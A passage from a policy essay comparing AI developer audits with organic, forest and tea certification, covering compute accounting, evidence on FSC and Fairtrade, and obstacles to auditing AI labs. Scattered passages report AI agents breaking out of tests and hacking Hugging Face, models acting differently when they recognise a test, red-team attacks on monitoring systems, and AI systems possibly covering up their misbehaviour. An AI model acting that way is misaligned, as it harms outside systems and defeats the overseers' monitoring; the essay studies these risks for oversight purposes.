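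Laws can also require developers to report their own incidents, but which incidents they must report depends on the wording. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require developers to report only a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage. The events would also have to occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach happened during a test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under the bill.

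An exemption for tests makes sense when a model misbehaves in a sealed environment, since the test is meant to find such behaviour. The exemption should end once a model reaches someone else's computer. Regulators could also require victims to report attacks by AI agents, then compare those reports with the developer's. This would resemble FSC's transaction verification, where two companies report the same sale.

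### Balancing the books on computing power

The closest AI equivalent of a farm's harvest is the computing power available to a developer. An auditor could compare the total on cloud providers' invoices with the uses the developer declares. For example, a developer that rents 100,000 chips for a year would have 876 million chip-hours to account for.

| | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Supplied by the cloud provider | 876 |
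| Declared: serving customers | 500 |
| Declared: training models | 200 |
| Declared: tests and experiments | 80 |
| Unexplained | 96 |

The 96 million unexplained chip-hours might be idle time, or they might have been used to train an undeclared model. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Illinois law, takes about 69 million chip-hours, so the unexplained hours could include a run of that size.

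This check becomes less reliable as developers grow. For a company with 100,000 chips, a run of that size uses about 8% of its yearly computing capacity. With a million chips, it would use 0.8%, which could easily go unnoticed among idle machines and rounding errors. The auditor would then need records for each group of chips, since a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks.

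Records of computing power also can't show whether a declared model is safe, just as grain volumes can't show whether a farmer sprayed the field. For that, the auditor could compare the model versions running on the developer's servers with its safety files, since every version should have a completed file. If the servers ran 14 versions in a year and the files covered 12, the developer would have to explain the other two, even if only its own staff had used them.

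Network records would be the most useful check on escaped agents. A test that the developer describes as isolated should send no external traffic, so even one connection is worth investigating. An automatic alert based on this rule could have exposed the faulty setup in Anthropic's tests on the first day, if it had covered the partner's systems.

A cloud provider's records are a useful outside check, although the provider may also have invested in the developer. If the developer owns its data centres, the auditor would have to work from chip purchases and electricity bills instead.

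## Did certified producers behave better than uncertified ones?

In Gabon and the Republic of Congo, researchers recorded more large animals in certified logging forests than in uncertified ones. In Mexico, certification had no detectable effect on deforestation. In India, workers on certified and uncertified tea plantations earned almost the same wages. These comparisons are better evidence about certification than a list of scandals, because they include producers without certificates. They can still mislead, because producers choose whether to apply.

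### Finding good producers or improving bad ones

A forest manager who already logs carefully can get certified cheaply because little has to change, while one who clears large areas would first have to give up income. If careful managers apply more often, which researchers call self-selection, certified forests will look better than uncertified ones even if certification changes nothing.

A certificate can identify good conduct without causing it. That may be enough for buyers, because someone who wants furniture from a well-managed forest doesn't need to know whether the manager would have behaved as well without the label. But a regulator usually also wants certification to reduce harm, and certifying companies that were already careful doesn't do that.

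Researchers have two main ways to separate the effect of a certificate from self-selection. In matching, they compare each certified producer with uncertified ones that resemble it, for example in size, location and ownership. This works only for features that they can measure, and a manager's attitude to the forest rarely appears in a database. In a before-and-after comparison, they follow the same producers over time, so lasting differences between them matter less. But prices, laws and weather also change over time, so researchers often combine the methods:

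effect = (certified after − certified before) − (uncertified after − uncertified before)

Suppose certified forests lost 0.8% of their trees a year before certification and 0.5% afterwards, while similar uncertified forests went from 0.9% to 0.7% over the same period. Comparing the two groups only at the end would suggest that certification reduced annual losses by 0.2 percentage points, and comparing only the certified forests before and after would suggest 0.3 points. The combined method subtracts the uncertified forests' 0.2-point improvement from the certified forests' 0.3-point improvement, which gives 0.1 points. Even this figure could be wrong if, for example, the owners of the certified forests had hired better managers just before they applied.

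### Residues in organic food

A laboratory test can detect a banned substance, as it did with the Mexican raspberries, but it can't always show how the substance got there, since spray can drift from a neighbour's field. It also misses chemicals that broke down before sampling.

Clean samples, like those USDA took from organic soybean meal, don't show what certification achieved. USDA would need results from similar uncertified meal for comparison. If the organic samples were cleaner, that would be enough for a shopper trying to avoid pesticides. A regulator would also want to know how many of the farms had sprayed before they became organic, because a farmer who never used pesticides can get certified without changing anything in the field.

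### Forest clearing in Mexico

*Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015) combined matching with comparisons over time. The study used satellite images to measure annual deforestation in 3,010 Mexican forests from 2001 to 2012. All had logging permits, and 64 held an FSC certificate at some point.

The certified forests were larger than the uncertified ones, averaging about 19,000 hectares against 3,200, and were farther from cities. Communities owned 94% of the certified forests and 39% of the others. To make the groups more alike, the researchers matched each certified forest with the four uncertified ones in its region that looked most likely to have sought a certificate, based on features such as size, altitude and distance from cities. This left 205 forests. The researchers then followed each forest over time and adjusted for changes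 in rainfall, temperature, population and the volume of timber its permit allowed.

On average, about 0.1% of a forest disappeared each year, whether or not it was ever certified. After matching, clearing was 0.03 percentage points a year higher under certification, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The result was similar when the researchers included only selectively logged forests, split the country into regions, or compared certified forests with the same forests in years when they weren't certified.

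However, the study doesn't prove that certification had no effect. Judging by the rounded figures in the paper, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.03 points a year to a rise of about 0.09. A fall of 0.03 points would be worthwhile, since it is roughly a quarter of the average loss. The range is wide partly because certificates were in force in only about 220 of the 18,103 yearly observations.

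The researchers also measured clearing across each whole forest, because most permits lacked usable maps of the logging zones. This made any benefit confined to those zones harder to detect. Satellite images of cleared land also can't show whether workers had helmets or loggers spared rare species, both of which might matter to an FSC auditor.

Early campaigns for certification in Mexico concentrated on forests that were already well managed, which is one reason to expect a small effect. The corrections that auditors requested are another. Blackman, Raimondi and Cubbage (2014), in *Does Forest Certification in Developing Countries Have Environmental Benefits?*, examined 1,162 of these requests, issued to 35 Mexican forests. Most concerned minor procedural matters, and the requests dealt more with social, economic and legal issues than with environmental changes on the ground.

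Studies of auditors' demands in other countries are more favourable, according to the literature review by Blackman and colleagues. Newsom and Hewitt (2005) found that most demands in 129 certified forests in 21 countries required real changes on the ground. Peña-Claros and colleagues (2009) examined 123 forests in ten Latin American and Caribbean countries, where auditors raised the same issues less often at recertification than at the first certification. The forests may have improved, but part of the decline could come from the auditors, since auditors of consumer-goods factories also recorded fewer violations when someone on the team had been there before.

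### What happened to forests elsewhere

Research from other countries gives mixed results. *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?* (Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues, 2025) summarises many of the studies, including several that used matching.

| Place | Result for FSC-certified forests |
|---|---|
| Chile | 13% less conversion of natural forest to plantations |
| Indonesia | Less forest loss around villages with certified logging |
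| Peru, three regions | 0.1% less forest loss in one region |
| Cameroon, four regions | 0.03% less forest loss in one region |
| Peruvian Amazon, a separate study | No difference in deforestation |
| Sweden | No reduction in forest degradation |

Blackman and colleagues report that certification in Indonesia reduced deforestation but increased "perforation", meaning that more small gaps opened inside the remaining forest.

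The best recent evidence in favour of FSC may come from Brazil. Rana and Sills (2024), in *Inviting oversight*, found lower rates of forest loss where managers had obtained certification, though the result held better in some regions than in others. According to FSC, they compared certified areas in the states of Pará and Rondônia with uncertified ones at similar distances from roads, sawmills and cities. They conclude that certification can help most where government is weak and the pressure to clear land is high. This could partly explain why the results differ from those in Mexico, where owners were clearing little forest to begin with. It doesn't explain why one study of the Peruvian Amazon found no effect.

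Dröge and colleagues also looked for a national effect, using data on more than 113 countries from 2005 to 2019. Countries with more certified forest did not lose significantly less forest, whether the certificates came from FSC or its rival PEFC. But national totals could easily hide a real benefit. FSC covered about 5% of the world's forest in 2019. If certification covered 5% of a country's forest and cut losses there by a fifth, national losses would fall by only 1%, less than a bad fire season could add. The researchers also note that they lacked precise maps of certified forests.

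In August 2025, the Green Climate Fund's evaluation unit published *Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests*, a systematic review by Doswald, Murat and Prowse. It considered only studies designed well enough to show cause and effect. The studies on certification were too few and too different to combine into an average effect, so there is still no reliable figure for how much forest FSC certification saves, three decades after it began.

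### Elephants and rodents in Central Africa

Logging roads open remote forest to hunters, who can do more damage to wildlife than the logging itself. FSC-certified companies try to limit hunting by closing old roads, banning the transport of wild meat, supplying workers with other meat and sending out rangers.

In *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024) used camera traps to compare seven pairs of logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, with one certified and one uncertified concession in each pair. They placed 28 to 36 cameras in each concession. The two sites in each pair were similar in altitude and in distance from roads, rivers, villages and protected areas. The cameras took nearly 1.3 million photos of 55 mammal species.

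| Animals | Encounters in certified concessions, relative to uncertified ones |
|---|---|
| All mammals | 1.5 times as many |
| Over 100 kg | 2.7 times |
| 30–100 kg | 2.5 times |
| 10–30 kg | 3.5 times |
| Under 10 kg | No difference |
| Forest elephants | 2.5 times |
| Rodents | No difference |

The pattern is consistent with certified companies reducing hunting. Hunters prefer large animals, which also take longer to recover, and the researchers found fewer signs of hunting in the certified concessions. The advantage for animals over 10 kg appeared in all seven pairs. If each pair were equally likely to favour either side, all seven would favour the certified one 1 time in 128.

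That result makes luck an unlikely explanation, but doesn't rule out self-selection. The cameras recorded the concessions only after certification, so nobody knows how many elephants lived there before. Companies that already had abundant wildlife or employed rangers might have found FSC's requirements easier to meet. The researchers included every company in the region with an FSC certificate between 2018 and 2021 except one, which refused them access. If that company had something to hide, leaving it out makes the certified group look better than it was.

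Elephants also range across several concessions and avoid places where people hunt them, so certified concessions may attract elephants from uncertified ones. If two neighbouring concessions each had 100 elephants and 40 moved from one to the other, the second would have 2.3 times as many as the first, but the total would be unchanged. A refuge is still valuable if the elephants that move there survive, but the ratio in the table would exaggerate the gain for the whole population.

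Zwerts and colleagues acknowledge that encounters depend on the animals' activity as well as their number, and that they lacked precise logging histories for most concessions. The funders in the university's listing for *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* include WWF's Dutch and German branches and a programme that promotes certified logging. This is a reason for other researchers to repeat the study, though the funders could hardly have influenced which animals the cameras recorded.

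For a timber buyer who cares about wildlife, the evidence is already quite good, since certified concessions had more large animals. A government deciding whether to require certification would have less evidence until someone counts the animals before and after certification.

### Tea plantations with and without a label

*The Global Business of Forced Labour* (LeBaron, 2018) examined whether ethical labels protected workers. LeBaron's team surveyed 536 workers on 22 tea plantations in Assam and Kerala, India, and interviewed another 61 at length. The certified plantations held labels from Fairtrade, Rainforest Alliance, Ethical Tea Partnership or Trustea, and some had more than one. The team held the interviews away from the plantations so that managers could not listen in.

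| What tea workers reported | Certified plantations | Uncertified plantations |
|---|---|---|
| No toilet | 30% | 20% |
| No electricity for part of the time | 40% | 23% |
| No water pump | 49% | 43% |
| Benefits withheld by management | 17% | 12% |
| Unfair deductions from wages | 36% | 45% |
| Work without pay | 2% | 4% |
| Had gone into debt | 54% | 53% |
| Interest above the legal limit of 21%, among those in debt | 69% | 42% |
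| Daily wage in Assam | 146 rupees | 145 rupees |
| Daily wage in Kerala | 312 rupees | 312 rupees |

LeBaron concludes that certification had little or no effect on labour standards. The wage results fit that conclusion, but some of the other differences between certified and uncertified plantations are large, and in most of those the certified plantations did worse. This doesn't show that certification made conditions worse, because workers on one plantation usually share the same facilities, which makes the survey closer to a sample of 22 plantations than of 536 independent people. If each group had eleven plantations of equal size, a single plantation without toilets would raise its group's share of workers without toilets by nine percentage points.

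The survey also took place at only one point in time. Plantations with bad reputations may have sought a label to reassure buyers, in which case they could have improved a lot and still perform worse than uncertified plantations. Self-selection can therefore make certification look worse than it is, as well as better.

Some of the workers' accounts are more direct evidence of gaming. One worker said that managers strictly enforced the use of safety equipment only while the certifier was visiting. Another said that people who spray pesticides should change their clothes and wash before going home, but that the company followed this routine only when the certifier came. These are individual accounts, so they can't show how common the practice was.

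Staging can't explain the missing toilets, however, because a manager can hand out masks just for the day of an audit but can't build toilets just for that day. An auditor who walked through the workers' housing could have seen that it had none. Either the auditors did not look, or they recorded the fault and the plantation kept its certificate while promising to correct it, or the standard allowed more than its wording suggests.

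Three of the four schemes required plantations to pay the legal minimum wage if it was higher than the agreed industry wage. LeBaron puts the minimum at 250 rupees a day for unskilled farm workers, but unions and employers in Assam had agreed on 137 rupees for tea. Certified plantations there paid 146. They would have had to raise wages by about 71% to reach 250, and a certifier that insisted on this would probably have lost most of its clients in Assam. Accepting the agreed industry wage as the standard was much easier for certifiers and plantations, but worse for workers. As in the dispute over felling in Ukraine, certifiers settled on the reading of an unclear rule that suited their clients.

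### Cocoa farms that nobody could sort

LeBaron had planned the same comparison for cocoa in Ghana, where her team surveyed 497 workers in 74 communities, but had to abandon it because nobody could reliably say which farms were certified. Among the workers, 95% did not know whether their farm was certified. The certificate belongs to a cooperative with many thousands of small farms, and farmers may sell some of their beans as certified and some as ordinary. Some farmers said working conditions were the same for both.

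One farmer said that to become certified, he only had to sell to a certified cooperative's buyers. Some schemes also left hired workers out of their cocoa assessments, although these workers were among the most vulnerable. If the people running a scheme can't identify who it covers, neither they nor outsiders can test whether it works.

In *Key Findings and Recommendations for Auditors and Certifiers*, LeBaron and Gore (2018) recommend that certifiers work with workers' organisations to get a truer picture of conditions. They also say that certifiers that can't close the gap between standards and practice should stop implying that workers on certified farms are better off.

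### Fairtrade's reply and its own study

Tim Aldred, head of policy and research at the Fairtrade Foundation, replied that Fairtrade had little influence in Assam. Only ten of more than 800 estates there were Fairtrade-certified, and some sold as little as 2% to 5% of their tea on Fairtrade terms, so the Fairtrade Premium, the extra sum buyers pay, was too small to change much. Aldred added that FLOCERT had withdrawn certificates in Assam. He also cited findings from banana plantations, where Fairtrade workers knew more about their rights and were more satisfied with their jobs than other workers, though their basic wages were similar. In *Strengthening our engagement in Assam’s challenging tea sector*, Rainforest Alliance welcomed the research and said it had identified the regions as high-risk years earlier.

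Low sales are a good explanation for a lack of new classrooms or clinics paid for by the premium, but a poor one for breaches of the standard, which a certified estate must meet however little Fairtrade tea it sells. LeBaron's percentages combine four schemes, so they can't show how Fairtrade estates performed on their own, but she found no consistent evidence that any one scheme did better than the rest.

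Fairtrade International had already commissioned its own study. For *Fairtrade certified Tea in the Hired Labour Sector*, Siegmann, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2019) visited eight certified and four uncertified estates in south India, Assam and Sri Lanka in 2016 and surveyed 392 workers. Typical base wages, which were set by industry-wide agreements, were identical on certified and uncertified estates in every region, ranging from €1.62 a day in Assam to €3.10 in south India. The researchers also found few consistent differences in workers' rights or working conditions.

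The main exception was health and safety, which had improved on certified estates, though other labels had also contributed. Siegmann and colleagues observe that most of the improvements, such as careful handling of farm chemicals and clean factories, also affected the quality of the tea. Tea pluckers still complained that they lacked toilets, shelter and protection from snakes and leeches. Workers valued what the premium paid for, including education, transport, raincoats and loans for months with little tea to pick.

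Siegmann and colleagues disclose several problems that could have distorted their results. Estate managers helped arrange the interviews and sometimes sat in on them. A tea plucker on a certified estate said, "They told me not to say anything bad about Fairtrade". Many people also mistook the researchers for Fairtrade auditors. These problems would make certified estates look better than they were.

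Other problems would hide a benefit of certification. Uncertified estates were reluctant to take part, and those that agreed were probably better run than most. In Assam, the only uncertified estate belonged to the same company as one of the certified ones. The researchers had hoped to compare conditions before and after certification, but many workers couldn't remember the earlier period well enough. They also surveyed only people who had worked on the estate since its first certified year, or an equivalent year on uncertified estates, which left out most temporary workers.

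Because these biases would shift the results in opposite directions, we can't tell from the study whether Fairtrade had a small effect on working conditions. Its finding on wages is much more reliable, because the agreements that set wages are public and LeBaron's separate survey found almost the same thing.

Fairtrade International's *Fairtrade response to ‘Fairtrade certified tea in the hired labour sector’* (2020) accepted that conditions needed urgent improvement. It argued that no single company or certifier could solve industry-wide problems. But it proposed changes to its own standard, including a wage requirement tied to the state minimum for farm workers and a committee through which workers would help monitor compliance.

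### Did it help if outsiders could check?

If dishonest or superficial audits were the main problem, certificates should be most reliable where an outsider can check the result without the producer's help. The table groups the findings by what the researchers measured.

| What researchers measured | Certified compared with uncertified | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Forest clearing | Less in Chile, Indonesia and parts of Brazil; no clear difference in Mexico | Satellite images |
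| Large mammals in Central Africa | More | Cameras, with permission to enter |
| Wages on tea estates | The same | Payroll records and workers' accounts |
| Toilets and electricity on Indian tea estates | Worse | A walk through the housing |
| Safety on tea estates | Better in Siegmann's study; sometimes staged, according to LeBaron's interviews | Only by being there on an ordinary day |
| Threats and abuse on Indian tea estates | Similar | Only through people willing to talk |

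The environmental results partly fit the idea that certification works better where violations are hard to hide. Certification did best on wildlife and in some studies of forest clearing, where a manager can't remove the evidence before an inspection. It did poorly on threats and abuse, which an employer can conceal.

Wages and toilets are exceptions to this pattern, because both are easy to check and certified plantations did no better than uncertified ones on either. Mexico is a weaker exception, because so little forest disappeared there that even perfect certification could have prevented only a small loss.

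Cost may explain the tea results better than visibility does. Closing an abandoned logging road costs a company little, whereas a 71% pay rise could put a plantation out of business if its competitors didn't follow. A certifier can easily detect a wage below the standard and still decide not to enforce the standard. Better measurement would help only when the certifier is unaware of a violation. Otherwise, the remedy is a clear requirement and a sanction that the certifier has to impose.

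This explanation is based on a few studies in very different industries, so it could easily be wrong. The forest studies mostly used matching, while the tea studies mainly compared estates at a single point in time. Some of the contrast between forests and tea may come from this difference in methods rather than from certification itself.

### Finding out whether AI audits work

If a law requires every frontier developer to undergo an audit, there is no similar unaudited company for comparison. Smaller developers would be a poor substitute because they train less capable models. Regulators would have to compare developers' behavior before and after the audits begin, so they would need to start collecting information beforehand. In Illinois, they have only until the end of 2027 to do this.

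Counting serious incidents wouldn't be enough to show whether certification worked. Suppose the industry had ten in the two years before audits began and seven in the two years after. Even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, the count would fall to seven or fewer about 22% of the time. Auditors might also uncover incidents that would otherwise have stayed hidden, so a successful scheme could raise the count.

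A regulator could learn more by comparing safeguards within the same company. It might list 40 of them, pick 20 at random for close audit, and have an independent team test all 40 six months later. If two of the audited safeguards and eight of the unaudited ones failed, a gap at least that favourable to auditing would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Random selection would stop the developer from putting forward its best safeguards. The comparison would miss any improvement that the threat of an audit brought to all 40, so it would probably understate the benefit of auditing.

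## What makes an AI developer harder or easier to audit than a farm or forest?

An organic inspector can walk the fields, count the cows and send a soil sample to a laboratory, while an AI auditor mostly reads files, questions staff and tests software. Much of what matters at a developer is out of public sight and can change within hours. But a developer records far more of its work than a farm does, and an auditor can run the same test on the same model thousands of times.

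### What the auditor examines

| | Farm or forest | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Main object | Soil, crops, animals, trees, working conditions | Models, the software around them, computers, company decisions |
| Typical records | Invoices, harvest and spray records, payroll | Test results, training logs, access permissions, notes of release decisions |
| Who sees violations | Workers, neighbours, buyers | Mostly staff and a few contractors |
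| What outsiders can test | Forest cover by satellite, residues in food | Public products only |
| Speed of change | Seasons | Hours to months |

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company because it can be unsafe even when the part an auditor checks is sound. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do damage when other software lets it carry out a long task with many tools. Guarding the public product also achieves little if a thief can copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, from a research server. Similarly, Randy Constant's certified fields were genuine, but most of the grain he sold came from elsewhere.

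An auditor needs access to staff as well as documents. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents and no staff to explain them gets no more done than an auditor with no documents.

Evaluators' access to one developer has grown quickly. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, the non-profit evaluator METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". Few forest auditors get office space at a logging company, but the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that six METR staff had office space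 and company computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same access as its own risk team.

### Keeping a promise and being safe

A farm that follows the organic rules produces organic food by definition, but a developer can follow its own safety framework and still have unsafe models. The framework is a prediction that certain steps will keep the risk low, and that prediction can be wrong.

Suppose a developer worries that thieves will want its latest model once the model can do most of an AI researcher's job. In its framework, the developer promises to survey 15 of its researchers and to tighten security if at least five say the model can do that much. Four say it can, so the developer doesn't change its security.

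An auditor who checks compliance confirms that 15 researchers answered and four said yes, fewer than the five needed to trigger the rule, so the developer passes. A second auditor checks whether the rule protects the model. If 40% of all the company's researchers would have said yes, a random sample of 15 would include fewer than five of them about 22% of the time. The auditor therefore gives the model 50 real research tasks, and it completes 35. The security is too weak for what the model can do, so the developer fails this check even though it broke no promise. The Illinois law requires only the compliance check.

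A published safety argument can rest on weak evidence even when its conclusion is probably right. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and judged the report's evidence inadequate. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and other evidence suggested that the model could not do such work. An auditor who checked only that the report existed and had gone to an outside reviewer would have learned little about the risk.

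Many frameworks also promise too little for a compliance audit to achieve much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's actual conduct could be better or worse.

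The wording of the companies' commitments matters most for an auditor. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and a company that promises only to consider a pause can hardly break that promise. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues also found that some had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

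Massachusetts may go further than Illinois. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that state legislators were negotiating a bill in November that would require yearly compliance audits and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. The evaluators would have to judge safety themselves, which takes more skill than checking whether a developer kept its promises.

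### Ways to game an AI audit

A developer that knows what a test involves can tune a model to it. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had optimised that version for conversation and released a different one for download. Its announcement mentioned the experimental version, but LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The ranking measures popularity, but a developer could also tune a version of a model for a safety test and release a different one.

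If an auditor used the same 500 harmful requests every year, the developer could train its model to refuse them. The model might then refuse 99% of those requests but only 80% of new ones. With 20 new requests, the auditor would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure. A small set of new requests can therefore help defend against this kind of gaming, as long as the developer cannot obtain them in advance. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on auditors' test material without consent.

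Test questions can also end up in training data by accident, because developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed this contamination among the problems with current assessments. If a model can answer 60% of medical questions it hasn't seen before, but has memorised the answers to 30 of the 100 on a test, it will score about 72%. Contamination can also work against the developer, because a model that has memorised a test of dangerous biology knowledge will look more dangerous than it is. To detect contamination, auditors can include a unique string of characters in the test material. A model that later reproduces the string has probably trained on that material.

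The version an auditor tests may differ from the one in use, even if the model stays the same. A developer can relax a filter, connect a new tool or change the model's standing instructions, and any of these can change the risk. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies at the end of 2025 frequently updated their systems without giving outside assessors access to reassess them. An auditor could check that the public version matches the audited one by comparing statistical patterns in their answers. This would catch a swapped model more easily than a new tool that only some customers can use.

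Developers can also keep risky work outside the audit's scope. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that customers may mistake a favourable but narrow report for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she has a financial interest in broader ones, but events in 2026 support her point. The break-in at Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's internal tests, and Anthropic's incidents began in tests that a partner had built. An audit limited to products on sale would have excluded both.

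That limit would also exclude the systems developers use to monitor their own AI agents. METR published the results of two attempts to defeat such systems, at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI in October. Each took three weeks and uncovered new vulnerabilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that if a law covers only models above a set amount of training computation, developers have a reason to keep models just below it. They would base coverage on the company instead, for example on its yearly spending on AI research. A developer then couldn't escape the rules by using a smaller model, though it might still move work to a partner.

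Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of preventing deception in safety tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut emissions during official tests and pollute more on the road. AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Krywko describes related research in which models answered more cautiously when they believed they were talking to AI lab employees.

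### Standards that go out of date

An AI standard can go out of date in a month. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. As Ball and Ramakrishnan explain, the smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a California bill of that year. A certificate based on training computation would not have reflected this change in capability.

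Supporters of private verification see this as an argument for their model. According to the essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, they say private verifiers are closer to the technology than any government agency and can keep standards current. Private verifiers may well update standards faster, but one that depends on its clients' goodwill could also change a standard in their favour, and outsiders would struggle to tell that from a genuine update.

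Frequent changes to the tests also make results harder to compare. If a developer's score rises from 70% to 85% in a year when the auditor replaced the test, the scores alone can't show whether safety improved. The auditor could run both the old and new tests that year, and the certificate could state which version of the standard was used. If a serious new danger emerged, the scheme would need to require a new test within weeks rather than at the next renewal.

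### Secret evidence

An AI auditor's best evidence may be too sensitive to publish, whereas forest certifiers can publish much of what they find without hurting the forest manager's business. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

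Anthropic's reason is plausible, since describing faster research methods could help competitors. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement, much of which they can't check. METR has the right to disclose which conclusions depended on redacted evidence, which helps readers see where that trust matters. Anthropic's chief executive has also said that the company could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor quoted by Krywko, still expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question". A second auditor with access to the unredacted material could settle some of these doubts without publishing any secrets.

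However, each extra auditor gives thieves another possible way to steal a developer's secrets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Auditors who work on a developer's premises and computers don't need to take away copies of weights or code. Secure hardware may eventually let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but Brundage and colleagues report trials only on small systems not in commercial use.

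### Finding people who are qualified and independent

In an accord that the White House released on September 29, 2026, some of the largest AI companies pledged to use independent auditors or evaluators. Desai notes that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

Few people are qualified to audit an AI developer. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match each role in the development team, because nobody else can judge that part of the work. Kevin Frazier, a law professor in Texas quoted by Irwin, says very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved.

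By a rough estimate, a strict scheme would need 15 to 30 full-time specialists for evaluations alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies that build frontier systems. Evaluating each company every four months would mean 15 to 30 evaluations a year, and the estimate assumes that each takes six people two months. Compliance audits and repeat checks by a second team would require more staff. This is far fewer people than organic inspection needs, but the developers want to hire the same specialists and can pay them more. Money is probably not the main obstacle for every evaluator, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

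Many experts also own shares in the companies that need auditing. IT之家 reported in October that Anthropic was planning a stock market listing at a valuation above $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, a former engineer with 0.001% of the company would hold $20 million in shares and could lose a lot from a damning report. Staff who leave a company before it goes public may not be able to sell their shares quickly.

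Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit and that everyone else on the team disclose any stake they have. Recent employees could also answer specific technical questions without leading the audit. This seems a reasonable compromise, as long as shareholders don't do the work while the lead auditor just signs the report.

Similar conflicts can affect the bodies that write audit standards. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI, which is developing such standards, had received donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. Those donors may want tougher audits and may know what auditors should examine, but some could also own shares that would lose value under a tough standard. METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff, and Anthropic doesn't pay METR for its work there, according to IT之家.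 Even an unpaid evaluator could lose its access if a developer dislikes its reports.

Working inside a company creates a conflict of interest that is mostly social. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks come to see the staff as friends. FSC limits how many consecutive audits an auditor can carry out for one client, and a developer's resident auditors could rotate in the same way. Rotation would be harder than in forestry, because each newcomer might need months to learn the company's systems.

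### What makes developers easier to audit

An AI regulator would have five to ten American developers to cover, so it could examine every one closely with fewer inspectors than USDA's organic programme uses. That programme has more than 47,000 certified operations, and most receive no surprise visit in a given year.

Developers' records are also detailed and easy to search. METR read thousands of logs when it helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, IT之家 reported. Someone investigating an undeclared pesticide treatment from last spring probably wouldn't find even an invoice. But an auditor can rely on logs only if neither the staff nor the models can alter them. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour and advised companies to protect their monitoring tools as critical security equipment.

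An auditor can retest a stored model in its original state, which it can't do with a harvested field. If researchers discover a new danger in June, the auditor can test the model it approved in January to find out whether the danger was already there. The developer would have to store the filters, instructions and tools along with the model, or the auditor might be testing a different system.

Repetition also helps find rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, an auditor who runs 5,000 independent attempts has a 99.3% chance of seeing it at least once. Even after 5,000 attempts without a failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, which would mean 600 failures in a product that handled a million similar requests a day.

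Developers can afford frequent audits. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one $1 million or more, and continuous checking several million dollars a year. An organic inspection in Europe costs around €1,000. But $5 million is only 0.1% of revenue for a developer that takes in $5 billion, so cost doesn't justify relying on one visit a year. Desai describes a new service that already offers more frequent testing to companies with AI agents, combining a SOC 2 security examination with certification and quarterly retesting.

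### Which lessons carry over?

| Lesson from the older schemes and audit studies | Does it apply to AI developers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors chosen by their clients have a reason to be lenient | Fully | The incentive comes from fees and access, whatever the auditor examines |
| Finding a violation achieves little unless someone acts on it | Fully | A developer can ignore a report as easily as a tea estate can |
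| Comparing records from two parties exposes false ones | Mostly | Cloud providers and customers hold useful records, but not of every internal activity |
| Surprise visits show ordinary conduct | Less well | Unexpected requests for files and interviews have to replace much of the visit |
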